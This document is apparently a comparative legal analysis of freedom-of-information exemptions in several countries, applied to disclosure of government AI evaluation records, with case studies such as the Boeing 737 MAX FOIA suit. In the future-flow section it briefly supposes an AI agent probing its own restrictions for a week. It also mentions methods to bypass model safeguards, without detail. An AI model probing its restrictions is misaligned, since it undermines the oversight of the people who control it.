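Agencies often depend on suppliers to explain why release would hurt them, so the notice a supplier receives before disclosure is also its chance to give that explanation. The Labor Department asked contractors whether they objected to releasing their workforce reports, then disclosed the reports of every contractor that did not object. The FDA and Sarepta exchanged proposed redactions for weeks, and Sarepta then joined the lawsuit as a defendant. By contrast, the Bureau of Prisons produced no statements from its drug suppliers and failed to convince the D.C.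 Circuit. In another 2022 case, a trial court found that the Department of Agriculture had offered no admissible evidence for using Exemption 4 to withhold records about meat and poultry plants early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Aug. 5, 2022* (2022). A developer that does not respond to CAISI's notice similarly risks having its information released.

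A supplier can also sue to stop a release, in a case known as a reverse-FOIA suit. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA gives suppliers no right to block disclosure, because its exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not require them to. Suppliers can instead challenge the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. They usually argue that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

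The D.C. Circuit has held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. Therefore, CAISI generally could not publish a developer's confidential scores simply because it thought the public would benefit.

The 2016 foreseeable harm standard lets an agency withhold information without showing harm if law prohibits disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act may be such a law. If it is, the standard would make almost no difference to Exemption 4. A requester could argue that the act permits disclosures that other law authorizes, and that FOIA authorizes release where no harm is foreseeable. Chin did not need to decide the question because Sarepta had shown harm, and Johnstone expressly left it open in 2025.

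### The Boeing 737 MAX documents

The closest existing parallel to a request for AI evaluation records is a lawsuit over the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger plane. On 29 October 2018 one crashed minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then grounded the model.

The main cause was software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wings, which made the plane more likely to stall in some conditions. Boeing wrote MCAS to counter this. Boeing told the FAA that the software would operate only in an unusual high-speed turn and that pilots needed no special training on it. A Boeing employee later realized that MCAS could activate at ordinary flying speeds, but the company did not correct what it had told the FAA, so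 pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. A single faulty sensor could make the software push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing admitted the deception in an agreement with prosecutors.

Boeing redesigned the system, and in November 2020 the FAA let the plane return to service. Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, had asked for the documents behind the FAA's review. The FAA found more than 100, released some, and withheld or redacted most under Exemption 4. Before the appeal hearing, FlyersRights' *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* warned that public access to health and safety data at every federal agency was at stake. A unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against the group on all points in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), in an opinion by Tatel.

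The group accepted that Boeing customarily kept the information private, but argued that officials had promised openness. The head of the FAA had told Congress that transparency was one of the keys to restoring public trust, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen on this subject". Both sides agreed that a supplier loses confidentiality if the government has explicitly told it that the information will become public. The court found that these general promises fell far short of that. FAA policy also barred the release of an applicant's proprietary information without its written permission. Public statements in favor of openness by CAISI or a developer would probably also fall short, but a clause in a testing agreement saying that particular results will be published would be much harder to dismiss.

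The documents included comments by FAA staff. The group argued that the agency could not have obtained its own comments from Boeing, and the court agreed. But the court allowed the redactions because releasing the comments in full would have revealed information from Boeing. The group proposed that an agency should be able to withhold passages that repeat or summarize a company's information, but not passages that analyze it. The court found no basis in FOIA for that rule. It did recognize that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without revealing the company's information, and that an agency that says it cannot do so must adequately explain why.

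This approach is similar to the one in *Merck Frosst*, the Canadian case about drug records, because the test is whether a passage would reveal the company's information, not who wrote it. For AI evaluations, the result depends on how specific the tester's comments are. It would be easy to justify redacting a remark that a safety filter fails because of a design the developer described in confidence, but harder to justify redacting a remark that the filter fails often.

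Flyers Rights also argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance with safety regulations had become a kind of secret law, because the FAA had accepted them. US courts do not let agencies keep secret the rules they apply, though none had used this principle to limit Exemption 4. The court did not decide whether the principle could limit the exemption, because it found that the methods were not law. Boeing had developed them for the MAX, and no regulation required the FAA to accept them for any other plane.

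On partial release, the group offered no evidence that the FAA had withheld more than it should, while the agency and Boeing gave detailed reasons for the withholding. The agency said further editing would have left only meaningless sentence fragments, and a Boeing paralegal explained that even the tables of contents showed how the company proved its planes were safe. The FAA had also rejected some of Boeing's objections, which the company then withdrew. Of four documents containing the agency's comments, the FAA released two in redacted form and withheld two entirely. The court took the difference as a sign that the agency had considered each document separately.

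Boeing's past dishonesty had no effect on the outcome. It was perhaps the best reason for outsiders to check the FAA's work, but FOIA has no general public interest override, so the court could not weigh it against confidentiality. The FAA did publish a summary of its review, but the public did not get most of the evidence behind it. CAISI could end up in the same position if it published its conclusions about a model but withheld the developer's documents.

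The case has limits as a precedent for AI. Boeing needed the FAA's permission to fly, but developers do not need CAISI's permission to release a model. The opinion also does not discuss foreseeable harm. Boeing said that disclosure would help its competitors, and the FAA agreed, but the court did not have to decide what the 2016 foreseeable-harm standard required. *Flyers Rights* therefore does not prevent a requester who wants CAISI's records from raising that issue in Washington.

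### The sample file under Exemption 4

The table applies these rulings to the capability scores in part (A) and the evaluators' conclusions in part (E), assuming that CAISI holds the file and the model is unreleased. The last column covers a hypothetical federal law that would require developers to submit their own results and allow testing.

| Information | Voluntary submission | Required submission |
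|---|---|---|
| (A) Developer's own scores | Probably exempt if the developer can point to some commercial harm | Probably exempt, unless the developer knew that the scores would become public |
| (A) Testers' scores | Probably not exempt | Probably not exempt |
| (E) Evaluators' conclusions | Not exempt, except for passages that would reveal confidential information from the developer | The same |

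The developer's own scores describe how its product performs, and the developer supplied them under an agreement that presumably promises to keep them private. A requester could still argue that developers do not customarily keep such scores private, since they publish many of them in system cards. The developer would answer that it customarily keeps scores private until release. This answer seems convincing for a model that nobody outside the company and CAISI has seen, but less so for one that has been on sale for months.

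Publication during a lawsuit may not help the requester much, because the Second Circuit judges an agency's decision as of the time the agency made it. The requester might have to ask again. The published details also have to match the withheld ones. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington*, the D.C. Circuit required a requester to identify the specific information already in the public domain, and similar information was not enough. If the system card gives a score for the finished model and the file gives one for an earlier version, CAISI could say that the earlier score was still private.

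Foreseeable harm should not be difficult to show for these scores. A competitor that knew how well an unreleased model performed could change the timing or price of its own product. Harm might be harder to show for an old score from a withdrawn model.

The testers' score of 71 out of 90 is harder to withhold, because the developer gave CAISI access to the model, not the score. CAISI could cite *Flyers Rights* and argue that the score reveals something confidential about the model. But the FAA's comments in that case responded to documents Boeing had written and would have revealed their contents. A bare score does not repeat anything the developer told CAISI, and the developer might not have known the result itself. None of the rulings above involved a government's own tests of a private product, so the question is open, but the requester appears to have the better argument. If that argument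 prevails, CAISI would have to release its own scores with the developer's scores removed.

The same reasoning applies to the judgment in part (E) that the model would give real help to a skilled attacker. The judgment concerns a commercial product, but CAISI's evaluators reached it themselves. If they justified it by describing a feature that the developer had explained in confidence, CAISI could remove that description but would have to release the rest, unless another exemption applied, such as those for classified information (Exemption 1) or internal deliberations (Exemption 5).

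Before 2019, whether submission was voluntary or required made a large difference in Washington. *Critical Mass* protected voluntary reports without proof of harm, while required reports had to meet the *National Parks* test. *Argus Leader* removed most of this difference, and what remains depends mainly on the terms of the law. If Congress required developers to submit scores and provided for their publication, developers could not reasonably expect privacy. If the law said nothing about privacy, a court might have to decide whether information can be confidential without a government assurance of privacy, a question the Supreme Court left open.

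A legal requirement to submit information could also affect the proof of harm. Under the standard the Washington trial court adopted in 2019, harm to the supplier must also dissuade others from submitting similar information. That is harder to claim if the law requires them to submit it. *Seife* does not include this condition, so a developer in New York would need to show only harm to its own business.

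## How harm from disclosure must be proved

AISI cannot use section 41 to withhold what it finds out for itself, so it may have to rely on exemptions with a harm test, such as section 43(2) on commercial interests or section 31 on law enforcement. Canada's Access to Information Act and the EU's regulation on access to documents also contain harm tests, and US law has a foreseeable harm standard.

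These tests raise four questions:

1. What harm would disclosure do?
2. Does the exemption protect against that kind of harm?
3. Would disclosure cause it?
4. How likely is it?

UK practice tests for harm in three steps. Under ICO's *The prejudice test*, authorities should identify the interest that the exemption protects, then the nature of the harm and its causal link to disclosure, and finally its likelihood. ("Prejudice" is the UK act's usual word for harm.) The steps come from *Christopher Martin Hogan and Oxford City Council v IC* (2006), a decision about council vehicles by the Information Tribunal, which then heard freedom-of-information appeals.

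### What harm is claimed

In the UK the harm must be "real, actual or of substance", so trivial effects don't count. Canada's exemption for business information refers to "material financial loss or gain" to a company, or to prejudice to its competitive position. According to the law firm Harper Grey, the company has to show only one of these.

In two rulings on 22 January 2020, the EU's Court of Justice explained how precisely a company must describe the harm from disclosure. PTC Therapeutics had sent a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, as part of its application to sell a drug. MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet had sent the agency toxicology reports on a veterinary product. The EMA later decided to release the reports with some passages redacted. The companies sued, arguing that the EMA should have presumed the whole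 of each report to be confidential.

The companies lost their cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an EU body may presume that certain categories of document are confidential, but it may also examine each document individually, as the EMA did. A company that objects then has to explain how access could "specifically and actually undermine" its interests, by describing the nature, purpose and scope of the data and identifying the passages that would cause the harm if disclosed. PTC had not done so before the EMA made its decision, and the other two companies had not done so even in the General Court, the lower EU court that first heard the cases.

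HAI's *A busy week at the Court of Justice* reports that the Court went against the published opinion of its own adviser, Advocate General Hogan (who has no connection with the UK vehicle case). HAI campaigns for access to medicines.

The same access regulation applies to the European Commission, which receives reports from AI developers under the AI Act. Unless another law kept its report secret, a developer that told the Commission only that the whole report was sensitive would probably fail to prevent disclosure, as PTC did. It would do better to identify specific paragraphs, such as those on the design of a safety filter, and explain how a competitor could use them.

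### Whether the exemption protects against that harm

A company can describe a real harm but rely on an exemption that does not cover it. The drug companies also invoked an exception that protects EU bodies' decision-making. For some years after a medicine is approved, EU law stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's data. The companies argued that releasing their reports in that period would seriously undermine decisions on applications for generic versions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that those decisions would be separate from the ones on the companies' own products, which had been made before anyone asked for the reports.

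In *Hogan*, the exemption covered the kind of harm Oxford City Council feared. The council thought criminals would use details of its vehicles, and it relied on section 31(1)(a) of the UK act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime.

Section 43(2) protects the authority's own commercial interests as well as those of others. In *John Connor Press Associates Limited v Information Commissioner*, the Information Tribunal accepted that a public body's interests might suffer if the other side in a negotiation learned the terms of an earlier deal. Whether they would suffer depended on the nature of the information and on how similar the two deals were.

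Some of the worst harm from releasing an AI evaluation would not be commercial. If a criminal used a published method to get past a model's safeguards, the developer might lose customers, which section 43(2) covers, but the victims' losses would fall under section 31 or under section 38, on health and safety. An authority can rely on several exemptions at once, but it has to match each harm to the right one. Section 38 uses the word "endanger" in place of "prejudice", and the ICO considers this a different test.

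### Whether disclosure would cause it

The person resisting disclosure must also link the harm to the release of this particular information. *Disclosure of information*, from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, describes a 2023 ruling in which a tribunal repeated that the decision-maker must show "some causal relationship" between the release and the harm.

Harm that depends on how other people will react is especially hard to prove. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Community Safety and Correctional Services) v. Ontario (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2014) concerned a request for the number of registered sex offenders living in each area of Ontario, defined by the first three characters of the postal code. Ontario keeps its register confidential, partly because it believes this encourages offenders to register and report their addresses. The ministry claimed that people could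 use the numbers to identify individual offenders, and that offenders who merely feared this would stop complying with the law.

An Ontario ministry refused to release the number of registered sex offenders in each postal area. It claimed that the figures could identify offenders and that fear of being identified would make them less likely to comply with the registry. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner found too little evidence for either claim and ordered disclosure, and the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld her decision as reasonable. The second claim required both that the figures would frighten offenders and that the fear would change their behavior. Claims that disclosure would make AI developers less open with government testers also depend on a prediction about behavior.

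### How likely the harm must be

Most UK harm tests ask whether disclosure "would, or would be likely to" cause prejudice. *Hogan* explained the difference between the two phrases. Mr Hogan had asked Oxford City Council for information about its vehicles, including their identification numbers. The council worried that criminals could combine these numbers with other details to "clone" a vehicle, giving a stolen one the identity of a legitimate one. The Information Commissioner accepted this argument for the identification numbers but not for the rest of the information.

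The Information Tribunal agreed with the Commissioner. It explained that "would" requires the harm to be more probable than not, while "would be likely to" requires a real and significant risk, even if the harm is not more probable than not. The tribunal found that releasing the identification numbers met the lower level. In *John Connor* it had described that level as requiring more than a hypothetical or remote possibility. The Court of Appeal approved the *Hogan* approach in 2016. The approach applies to section 43(2) as well as to law enforcement. Solicitors Journal's *Public interest versus commercial prejudice* calls the lower level the "more elastic" of the two.

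An authority that claims only the lower level of likelihood has less to prove, but its case for secrecy may then be weaker under the public interest test. Both section 31 and section 43(2) are subject to that test, and *Hogan* held that the more likely the harm is, the more likely the balance is to favor secrecy. If an authority does not say which level it means, the Commissioner generally assumes the lower one, according to an earlier version of the ICO's *The prejudice test*.

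Canada has one standard, a "reasonable expectation of probable harm", which the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *Merck Frosst*, a 2012 case about drug records. The risk must be "well beyond the merely possible or speculative", but despite the word "probable", the court does not require proof that harm is more likely than not. Health Canada had asked Merck to show loss that was "immediate" and "clear", which the court thought too demanding, according to the law firm Blake, Cassels & Graydon (2012).

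In the sex offender case, Ontario's ministry argued for what it considered an easier test, a "reasonable basis for believing" that harm would follow, because it said public safety needed more protection than companies' business interests. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that this phrase means the same in practice as "could reasonably be expected to", and that one standard should apply wherever a Canadian access law uses the latter phrase. But it added that the amount and quality of evidence needed depend on the nature of the issue, including "the seriousness of the allegations or consequences". A public body that feared a biological attack could cite that passage, but it would still need evidence that disclosure made an attack more likely.

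The EU standard comes from the Court of Justice's reading of the access regulation. The IPKat (2020), an intellectual property blog, reports that in the drug cases the risk to a protected interest had to be "reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical". The Court did not specify how probable the harm had to be.

### Which standard is strictest

The table ranks the standards by how much likelihood a person resisting disclosure has to show.

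| Standard | Likelihood required | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| UK, "would" | "More probable than not" | Strictest |
| Canada | "Well beyond the merely possible or speculative" | Second, perhaps equal to the UK's lower level |
| UK, "would be likely to" | A "real and significant" risk | Third, perhaps equal to Canada |
| EU | "Reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical" | Least strict in its wording, but this is disputable |

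Only the first place in the ranking seems secure. Canada's standard and the UK's lower level both fall between possible and probable, and a court could describe the same risk in either standard's words. UK tribunals have also used stronger language for the lower level, such as a "very significant and weighty chance", which sounds at least as demanding as the Canadian phrase.

Whether the EU test ranks as lenient or strict depends on whether the ranking measures how likely the harm must be or how fully it must be explained. A risk can be foreseeable without being very likely, so the wording looks lenient. In practice, the Court demanded a detailed explanation for particular passages, and companies with genuine competitors lost because they did not give one. *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, by the German policy institute cep, concludes that the Court set a high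 bar for refusing access, and criticizes it for recognizing the risk that others might misuse the data but not acting on it. A developer with a well-documented but fairly unlikely harm might therefore do better under the EU rule than under the UK's "would" test, while one with a likely but vaguely described harm might do worse.

The US foreseeable harm standard resembles the EU's in its wording, though the Second Circuit applied it fairly leniently in *Seife*.

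### What evidence tribunals accept

Who must prove harm varies by jurisdiction. In the UK, the public authority must prove it, even when the harm would fall on someone else. In Canada, a company that goes to court to stop disclosure must prove the harm itself, as Merck had to. In the EU, the burden falls on whoever invokes the exception, so a company that objects to disclosure by the EMA must make the argument itself.

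A UK authority therefore needs its supplier's help to prove harm, as US agencies do. In the Derry airport case, the tribunal could imagine why an airline might fear the release of its contracts, but it refused to guess whether Ryanair's own interests would suffer, because it had no evidence.

Showing that a known competitor wants the documents does not seem to help a company much. The person who requested Merck's drug submissions was a competitor, according to Slaw's *Information Requests From Public Bodies*, and Jacobacci's *The principle of public access to EU documents and its exceptions* notes that a pharmaceutical company had asked for PTC's report. Merck and PTC both lost. A company that names a rival still has to explain how the rival might use the information.

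*Merck Frosst* suggests that a good explanation would connect the expected harm to particular pages. The court accepted that unpublished information can qualify for exemption if it would give competitors a head start in developing a product, as Smart & Biggar's *Supreme Court clarifies access to information principles* reports. But Merck did not prove that the particular pages met this test. The IPKat (2012) attributed the loss to Merck's strategy of treating the dispute as a test case in the hope of winning a very broad exemption for a whole category of information.

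The older information is, the harder it is to justify withholding it. John Latimer asked Hartlepool Borough Council how six local authorities had come to transfer 75% of Durham Tees Valley Airport to Peel, a property company. Some of the material dated from 2005. The council refused, the Commissioner ruled against it, and it lost its appeal. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Council fails in appeal over FOI request and commercial prejudice*, Judge Anisa Dhanji found that neither the council nor Peel had given a convincing reason for keeping the details private. Disclosing old information can still cause harm, for example if a company's method has not changed, but whoever opposes disclosure has to explain why. Developers often replace AI models within months, so test scores may lose their commercial value faster than the details of a property deal.

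The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court may judge a disclosure decision only on the information that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had when it made the decision, so witness statements that the drug companies produced afterwards were irrelevant. UK tribunals reconsider the whole case and can hear new witnesses, but they still look at the circumstances around the time of the request, much as the Second Circuit does.

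### A speculative claim: Elsbury v Information Commissioner

In 2025 the UK's First-tier Tribunal, which now hears these appeals, rejected a weakly supported claim of harm from disclosing information about AI. Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business that specializes in tax relief for research and development, had made the request in December 2023. He asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, whether and how the team that checks claims for this relief used large language models such as ChatGPT. His request covered the purposes, the providers, the safeguards for taxpayers' data and the results of any studies.

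HMRC confirmed in January 2024 that it held the information but refused to release it, saying that disclosure would prejudice tax collection. An internal review upheld the refusal. When Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner, HMRC said it should instead have refused to confirm or deny holding anything. The Commissioner agreed, reasoning that uncertainty about what HMRC held made fraudsters less confident of success, while a confirmation or denial would help them.

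The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) overturned that decision on 2 August. It found that HMRC had offered arguments but no evidence that confirming or denying would lead to more fraud. The tribunal called the risks the Commissioner had relied on "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". It also thought that HMRC could not withdraw a confirmation it had already given twice.

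The tribunal also considered the public interest, in case its other conclusions were wrong. Elsbury said that taxpayers had received letters from HMRC, some of them nonsensical, with American spellings and em dashes, and that businesses were abandoning legitimate claims because they distrusted the process. Nobody contested this evidence, since the Commissioner did not attend the hearing. The tribunal found it plausible that HMRC's secrecy was itself causing harm by discouraging honest claimants, which would defeat the purpose of the tax relief.

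The decision required HMRC only to say whether it held the information about its use of AI, and then either release it or refuse again with reasons. The ruling has limited value as a precedent because First-tier decisions do not bind other tribunals, and the detailed reasons why the judges found no causal link are in a confidential annex. Elsbury also succeeded partly because HMRC changed its position and the Commissioner was absent.

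Even so, AISI could face a similar dispute. Suppose it refused to say whether it had tested a company's model, arguing that an answer would move the company's share price or help attackers. After *Elsbury*, a tribunal would probably expect evidence of how a simple yes or no could do either. The refusal would be even harder to defend if AISI or the company had already mentioned the test in public.

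### When others already know the information

Disclosing what people already know cannot do much harm, so publication elsewhere weakens a harm claim on both causation and likelihood. The decision in *Hogan* depended partly on this, because some vehicle identification numbers were already public. The tribunal decided that the council's release would still add to what criminals could learn from existing sources, and so would raise the risk of crime. But it called the case finely balanced and expected that similar requests might succeed in future, particularly if the numbers became easier to find on the internet.

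Partial publication does not automatically defeat a claim that disclosure would cause harm. The claim depends partly on how easily people can already find the information and how much the official release would add. For example, if a few people online had already discussed a way to bypass an AI model's safeguards, an authority could argue that confirmation by a government tester would bring the method to many more people and show them that it works.

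Companies sometimes argue that a document is sensitive because of how it combines public and private material. The drug companies made a version of this argument in the EU cases, where the reports combined published and unpublished data. According to Allen & Overy's *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, the Court rejected it and looked for a concrete risk from releasing the unpublished data. Canadian law is slightly more favorable to companies. Mondaq's *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Canada* reports that a company's reliance on certain published studies, or its evaluation of them, may be confidential even though the studies are public, but the company has to prove this with evidence. An AI developer might make the same claim about its private assessment of a published attack on its model.

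A rival may already know information that the public does not, perhaps because it hired the developer's former staff or ran its own tests. The information may still count as confidential, but the claim of harm is weaker because disclosure would not give that rival the head start that the court recognized in *Merck Frosst*. The developer would have to show that other competitors, or customers, would learn something new and act on it. After a model's release, anyone with access can run many of the same tests, so the developer would need to explain what a competitor could learn from the government's score that it could not measure itself.

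## The future-flow argument

The future-flow argument is that if a public body releases what one company told it in confidence, companies will tell it less in future. This would be a loss to the government, whereas a developer that opposes disclosure usually points to its own losses. An official can therefore make the argument even if release would do the developer no commercial harm.

US courts considered this kind of harm under the *National Parks* test until the Supreme Court discarded it in 2019. Some other countries' statutes still mention the harm expressly.

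### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The government needs the information.
2. The supplier can choose how much to give.
3. Disclosure would make suppliers give less, or write less candidly.
4. That loss would outweigh what the public gains from disclosure.

Premise 3 predicts a loss of quantity and a loss of candour. In the first, information stops arriving, for example because a developer declines a test. In the second, the documents keep coming but contain less. Suppose the developer in the sample file has to report a second incident next year. A candid notification might admit that staff had seen the agent probing its restrictions for a week and had done nothing, while a guarded one might give the date and say the company has fixed the problem.

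A public body can count notifications, so it will probably notice if developers send fewer. It may never find out what a guarded notification left out, so a loss of candour is harder to prove or rule out.

### The statutes that contain it

At least four access laws include a version of the argument. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, which reviews refusals of access requests, explains that country's provision in *Confidentiality* (2020). Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, explains the Australian provision in *Part 6 conditional exemptions*. The Irish provision is in the *Freedom of Information Act 2014* (2014), as published in Revised Acts, an official collection of amended statutes.

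| Provision | Effect that disclosure must threaten | Why continued supply must matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, section 17(1)(b) | Similar information "no longer being supplied" | It must be in the public interest that supply continues |
| New Zealand, section 9(2)(ba)(i) | "prejudice the supply of similar information, or information from the same source" | It must be "in the public interest" that supply continues |
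| Australia, section 47G(1)(b) | "prejudice the future supply of information" to the government | The information must be for administering a law or an agency's other business |
| Ireland, section 35(1)(a) | "prejudice the giving to the body of further similar information" | It must be "of importance to the body" that supply continues |

Only Ontario and New Zealand expressly require continued supply to be in the public interest. Ireland's condition looks easier to meet, since information can be important to a department without benefiting anyone else. Australia's provision does not mention the public interest, but the OAIC advises that the loss of information must harm the agency's operations.

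All four laws also weigh the public interest in release separately, although in Ontario only a "compelling" interest can prevail. In Ontario and New Zealand, the public interest can therefore count both for protecting the supply of information and for disclosure.

The wording also affects which kind of loss counts. "Prejudice" is broad enough to include a loss of candour, and both the New Zealand and the Australian guidance refer to the quantity or quality of information. Ontario's "no longer being supplied" fits a loss of quantity better. A requester in Ontario could argue that a company that will keep reporting, but more guardedly, is still supplying similar information.

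Some of these provisions can cover information that did not come from the supplier. In New Zealand, information that an agency writes itself can be subject to an obligation of confidence if it is about another party and could affect that party's rights and liabilities. A government tester's findings about a developer's model might qualify. Ireland's exemption generally does not cover records that officials write in the course of their work, unless release would breach a duty of confidence owed to an outsider.

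### Two New Zealand decisions

In 2015 Ombudsman Ron Paterson accepted the argument in a case that resembles an AI evaluation. According to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Request for independent test results of product*, somebody had complained to the Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer law, that a company was making misleading claims about a product. The Commission asked the company for independent test results, which it sent on the basis that they were confidential. The Commission found the claims were not misleading and closed the case. The complainant then asked for the results.

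The Commission could have compelled the company to hand them over. But Paterson accepted there was a real risk that businesses under investigation would be less forthcoming or not cooperate fully in future. The company had sent more than the Commission asked for, including an explanation of technical data and advice about its industry. Paterson thought this "frank assistance" especially valuable because the Commission could not be expected to know every product it might investigate. He also found that the Commission had met the public interest by explaining why it took no action.

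His reasoning is mostly about candour. A legal demand might have produced the test results, but probably not the explanation of what they meant. CAISI and AISI are somewhat better placed than the Commission because they employ AI specialists, but they may still need a developer to explain how its safety filters work.

The argument partly failed in a Department of Corrections case that the Office of the Ombudsman's guide uses as an example. The requester wanted records of checks the department had made on a supplier before awarding it a contract. The Chief Ombudsman found that the department could release its due diligence report, except for detailed information about the supplier's operations and specific comments that overseas officials had made in confidence. Releasing the supplier's general information would not prejudice the future supply of information, because companies that want government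 contracts have commercial incentives to provide it.

The same decision accepted the argument for references about the supplier. Referees would be likely to give less complete answers if they expected publication, and the department needed full answers to judge the risks of a contract. But the department should still have released a summary showing how many references it obtained, their general nature and the positions the referees held.

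The difference appears to be what each source gained by giving information. The supplier wanted a contract, while the referees had little to gain from being frank. An AI developer can be in either position. It may want a government test because the results help it fix its model, but gain nothing obvious from describing an embarrassing incident.

### Information that developers already publish

One objection to premise 1 is that officials could read system cards, where developers publish much of their safety information. But developers choose what goes into a card, and a tester who wants the developer to fix a weakness before release cannot wait for the card.

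This reply defends secrecy only for what developers leave out. The Office of the Ombudsman advises that releasing information that is already public is less likely to prejudice future supply. It cites a 2017 case about codes of ethical conduct for animal testing, in which 25 of the 26 organizations that held codes had released them voluntarily. The Ombudsman rejected the future-flow argument in that case, partly because the content was "benign". Similarly, a government body would struggle to withhold a developer's biology test score if that developer and its competitors routinely published such scores.

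Premise 1 may otherwise be fairly easy to satisfy. The Office of the Information Commissioner's *Mr. X and Department of Health (the Department)* (2024) concerned emails that a pharmaceutical industry association had sent to Ireland's health department. The emails were about the association's transparency scheme and dated from when parliament was considering a bill on company payments to doctors. The requester objected that the emails were more than four years old and the bill was dead. The department replied that it might revive the policy and would then need to consult the association again. The investigator, Stephen Rafferty, accepted this. If information for possible work on a dormant policy is important enough, information about the dangerous capabilities of an unreleased AI model surely is too.

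### Legal duties to report

If the law requires companies to supply information, premise 2 seems to fail, since they can no longer choose to withhold it. Australia's OAIC takes this view, advising that "no claim of prejudice can be made" where an agency can obtain the information compulsorily or a business needs to supply it to get a benefit or grant. Under that rule, Paterson would presumably have had to reject the Commerce Commission's claim.

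New Zealand's Ombudsmen accept that the future-flow argument can apply even when the law requires people to supply the information. In 2017 one of them, Leo Donnelly, considered a request for ten years of catch records and accidental loss reports from a commercial fishing vessel. The law required fishers to file these reports, but according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Request for fisheries catch reports*, the ministry responsible for fisheries could not easily check them and depended largely on fishers' honesty. Donnelly found a real risk that release would make future reports less accurate, and he let the ministry withhold the records.

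The New Zealand approach seems more realistic, because a legal duty can secure a document without ensuring that it is as useful as it could be. The Office of the Ombudsman warns that release could lead suppliers to conceal information or give "only the bare minimum legally required". The Australian guidance counts a reduction in quality as prejudice, so it is odd that a legal duty to supply the information rules out the claim.

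An agency can argue that disclosing almost any required report might make the next one less frank, and a requester cannot easily disprove it. The New Zealand guide partly guards against weak claims of this kind by telling agencies to ask how far they can verify what they receive, and whether they could tell if it was inaccurate or incomplete. The argument is weaker when the agency can check the information itself. Testers with access to a model can rerun many of the developer's tests but cannot rerun an incident inside the company, so the risk of losing candour is greater for incident notifications than for test scores.

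Some requesters would argue that publication makes required reports more accurate, since outsiders may notice a false one. This could be true for an AI incident that affected another company, whose staff would know what had happened to their own servers. The argument is less convincing for an incident that nobody outside the developer saw.

### What suppliers gain, and what they threaten

Premise 3 is that suppliers will respond to disclosure by withholding information. The Corrections case is a reason to consider what they would lose by doing so. In government testing, CAISI and AISI find weaknesses that developers can fix, and developers can tell customers that a government body examined their models. A developer that withdrew from testing after one unwelcome disclosure would lose these benefits.

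A developer could replace some government tests by hiring private evaluators, who are not generally subject to access laws and whose contracts can keep their findings secret. A private firm may know less than the government about classified threats, so a developer might keep using CAISI for tests related to weapons or espionage and take the rest elsewhere. The government would then receive less information, but the loss would be much smaller than if the relationship ended. The government could also lose candour if the developer continued every test but stopped offering explanations.

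The evidence for premise 3 often comes from the supplier. In an Ontario case published by Lexum, a legal publisher, the mines ministry refused to release a technical report partly because the supplier, which had provided it voluntarily, said it would volunteer nothing more if the ministry released it. Such a statement is relevant, but a supplier can easily make it and nobody can test it before the decision. The best check is probably whether the supplier would be worse off if it carried out the threat.

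The public body's own view may be more useful, since it knows what it receives and how much it depends on goodwill. The OAIC says that the agency is usually best placed to identify a risk to future supply. If the agency does not claim such a risk, the supplier will find it harder to establish one. In the Information Commission's *Ms M and Health Products Regulatory Authority* (2023), an Irish medicines regulator had decided to release parts of its inspection records for a facility that handled human tissue. The facility argued that its entire written reply to the inspectors was exempt. Irish law presumed that the decision to release was justified unless the facility could show otherwise, and the investigator upheld it.

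### Whether one release deters others

A government can release one document without deterring every supplier. Access decisions depend on the particular information requested, so the release of an old test score does not mean that the next requester will get the design of a safety filter. In a 2007 New Zealand case, the victim of a railway accident asked for the procedures that a rail operator had given the police. The Ombudsman found that releasing fairly straightforward documents of this kind would not be likely to deter operators from supplying more.

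But suppliers also watch what happens to others, and the laws allow for this. Ireland's provision covers future information from "the same person or other persons". Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so if CAISI released a confidential report from one of them, the others would soon hear about it. Their lawyers could also read any court decision and work out which of their own documents it put at risk.

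Companies may worry about disclosures that have not happened. A bill before New Zealand's parliament would permanently remove footage from onboard fishing boat cameras from the access law, because of concerns that fishing operators would hold back information for fear of bad publicity. Chief Ombudsman John Allen opposed this in *Ombudsman's comments on Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026), saying that there had been only a handful of complaints about access to the footage and that no Ombudsman had needed to recommend releasing a recording in full.

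Allen used this record to show that existing law already protected the industry. The record is also a problem for the future-flow argument, because if operators are afraid despite it, withholding one more recording may do little to reassure them. A public body would then have to show that the particular disclosure would make suppliers more cautious than they already were.

### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

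Premise 4 compares a fairly certain benefit, that the public learns what is in the document, with a future loss that may not happen. Even so, Ireland's Supreme Court held in 2020 that once the exemption applies, a general principle of openness is not enough to justify disclosure, and there must be a "sufficiently specific, cogent and fact-based reason". Rafferty applied this test to the pharmaceutical emails and found that releasing them would not add to public understanding of the industry's lobbying.

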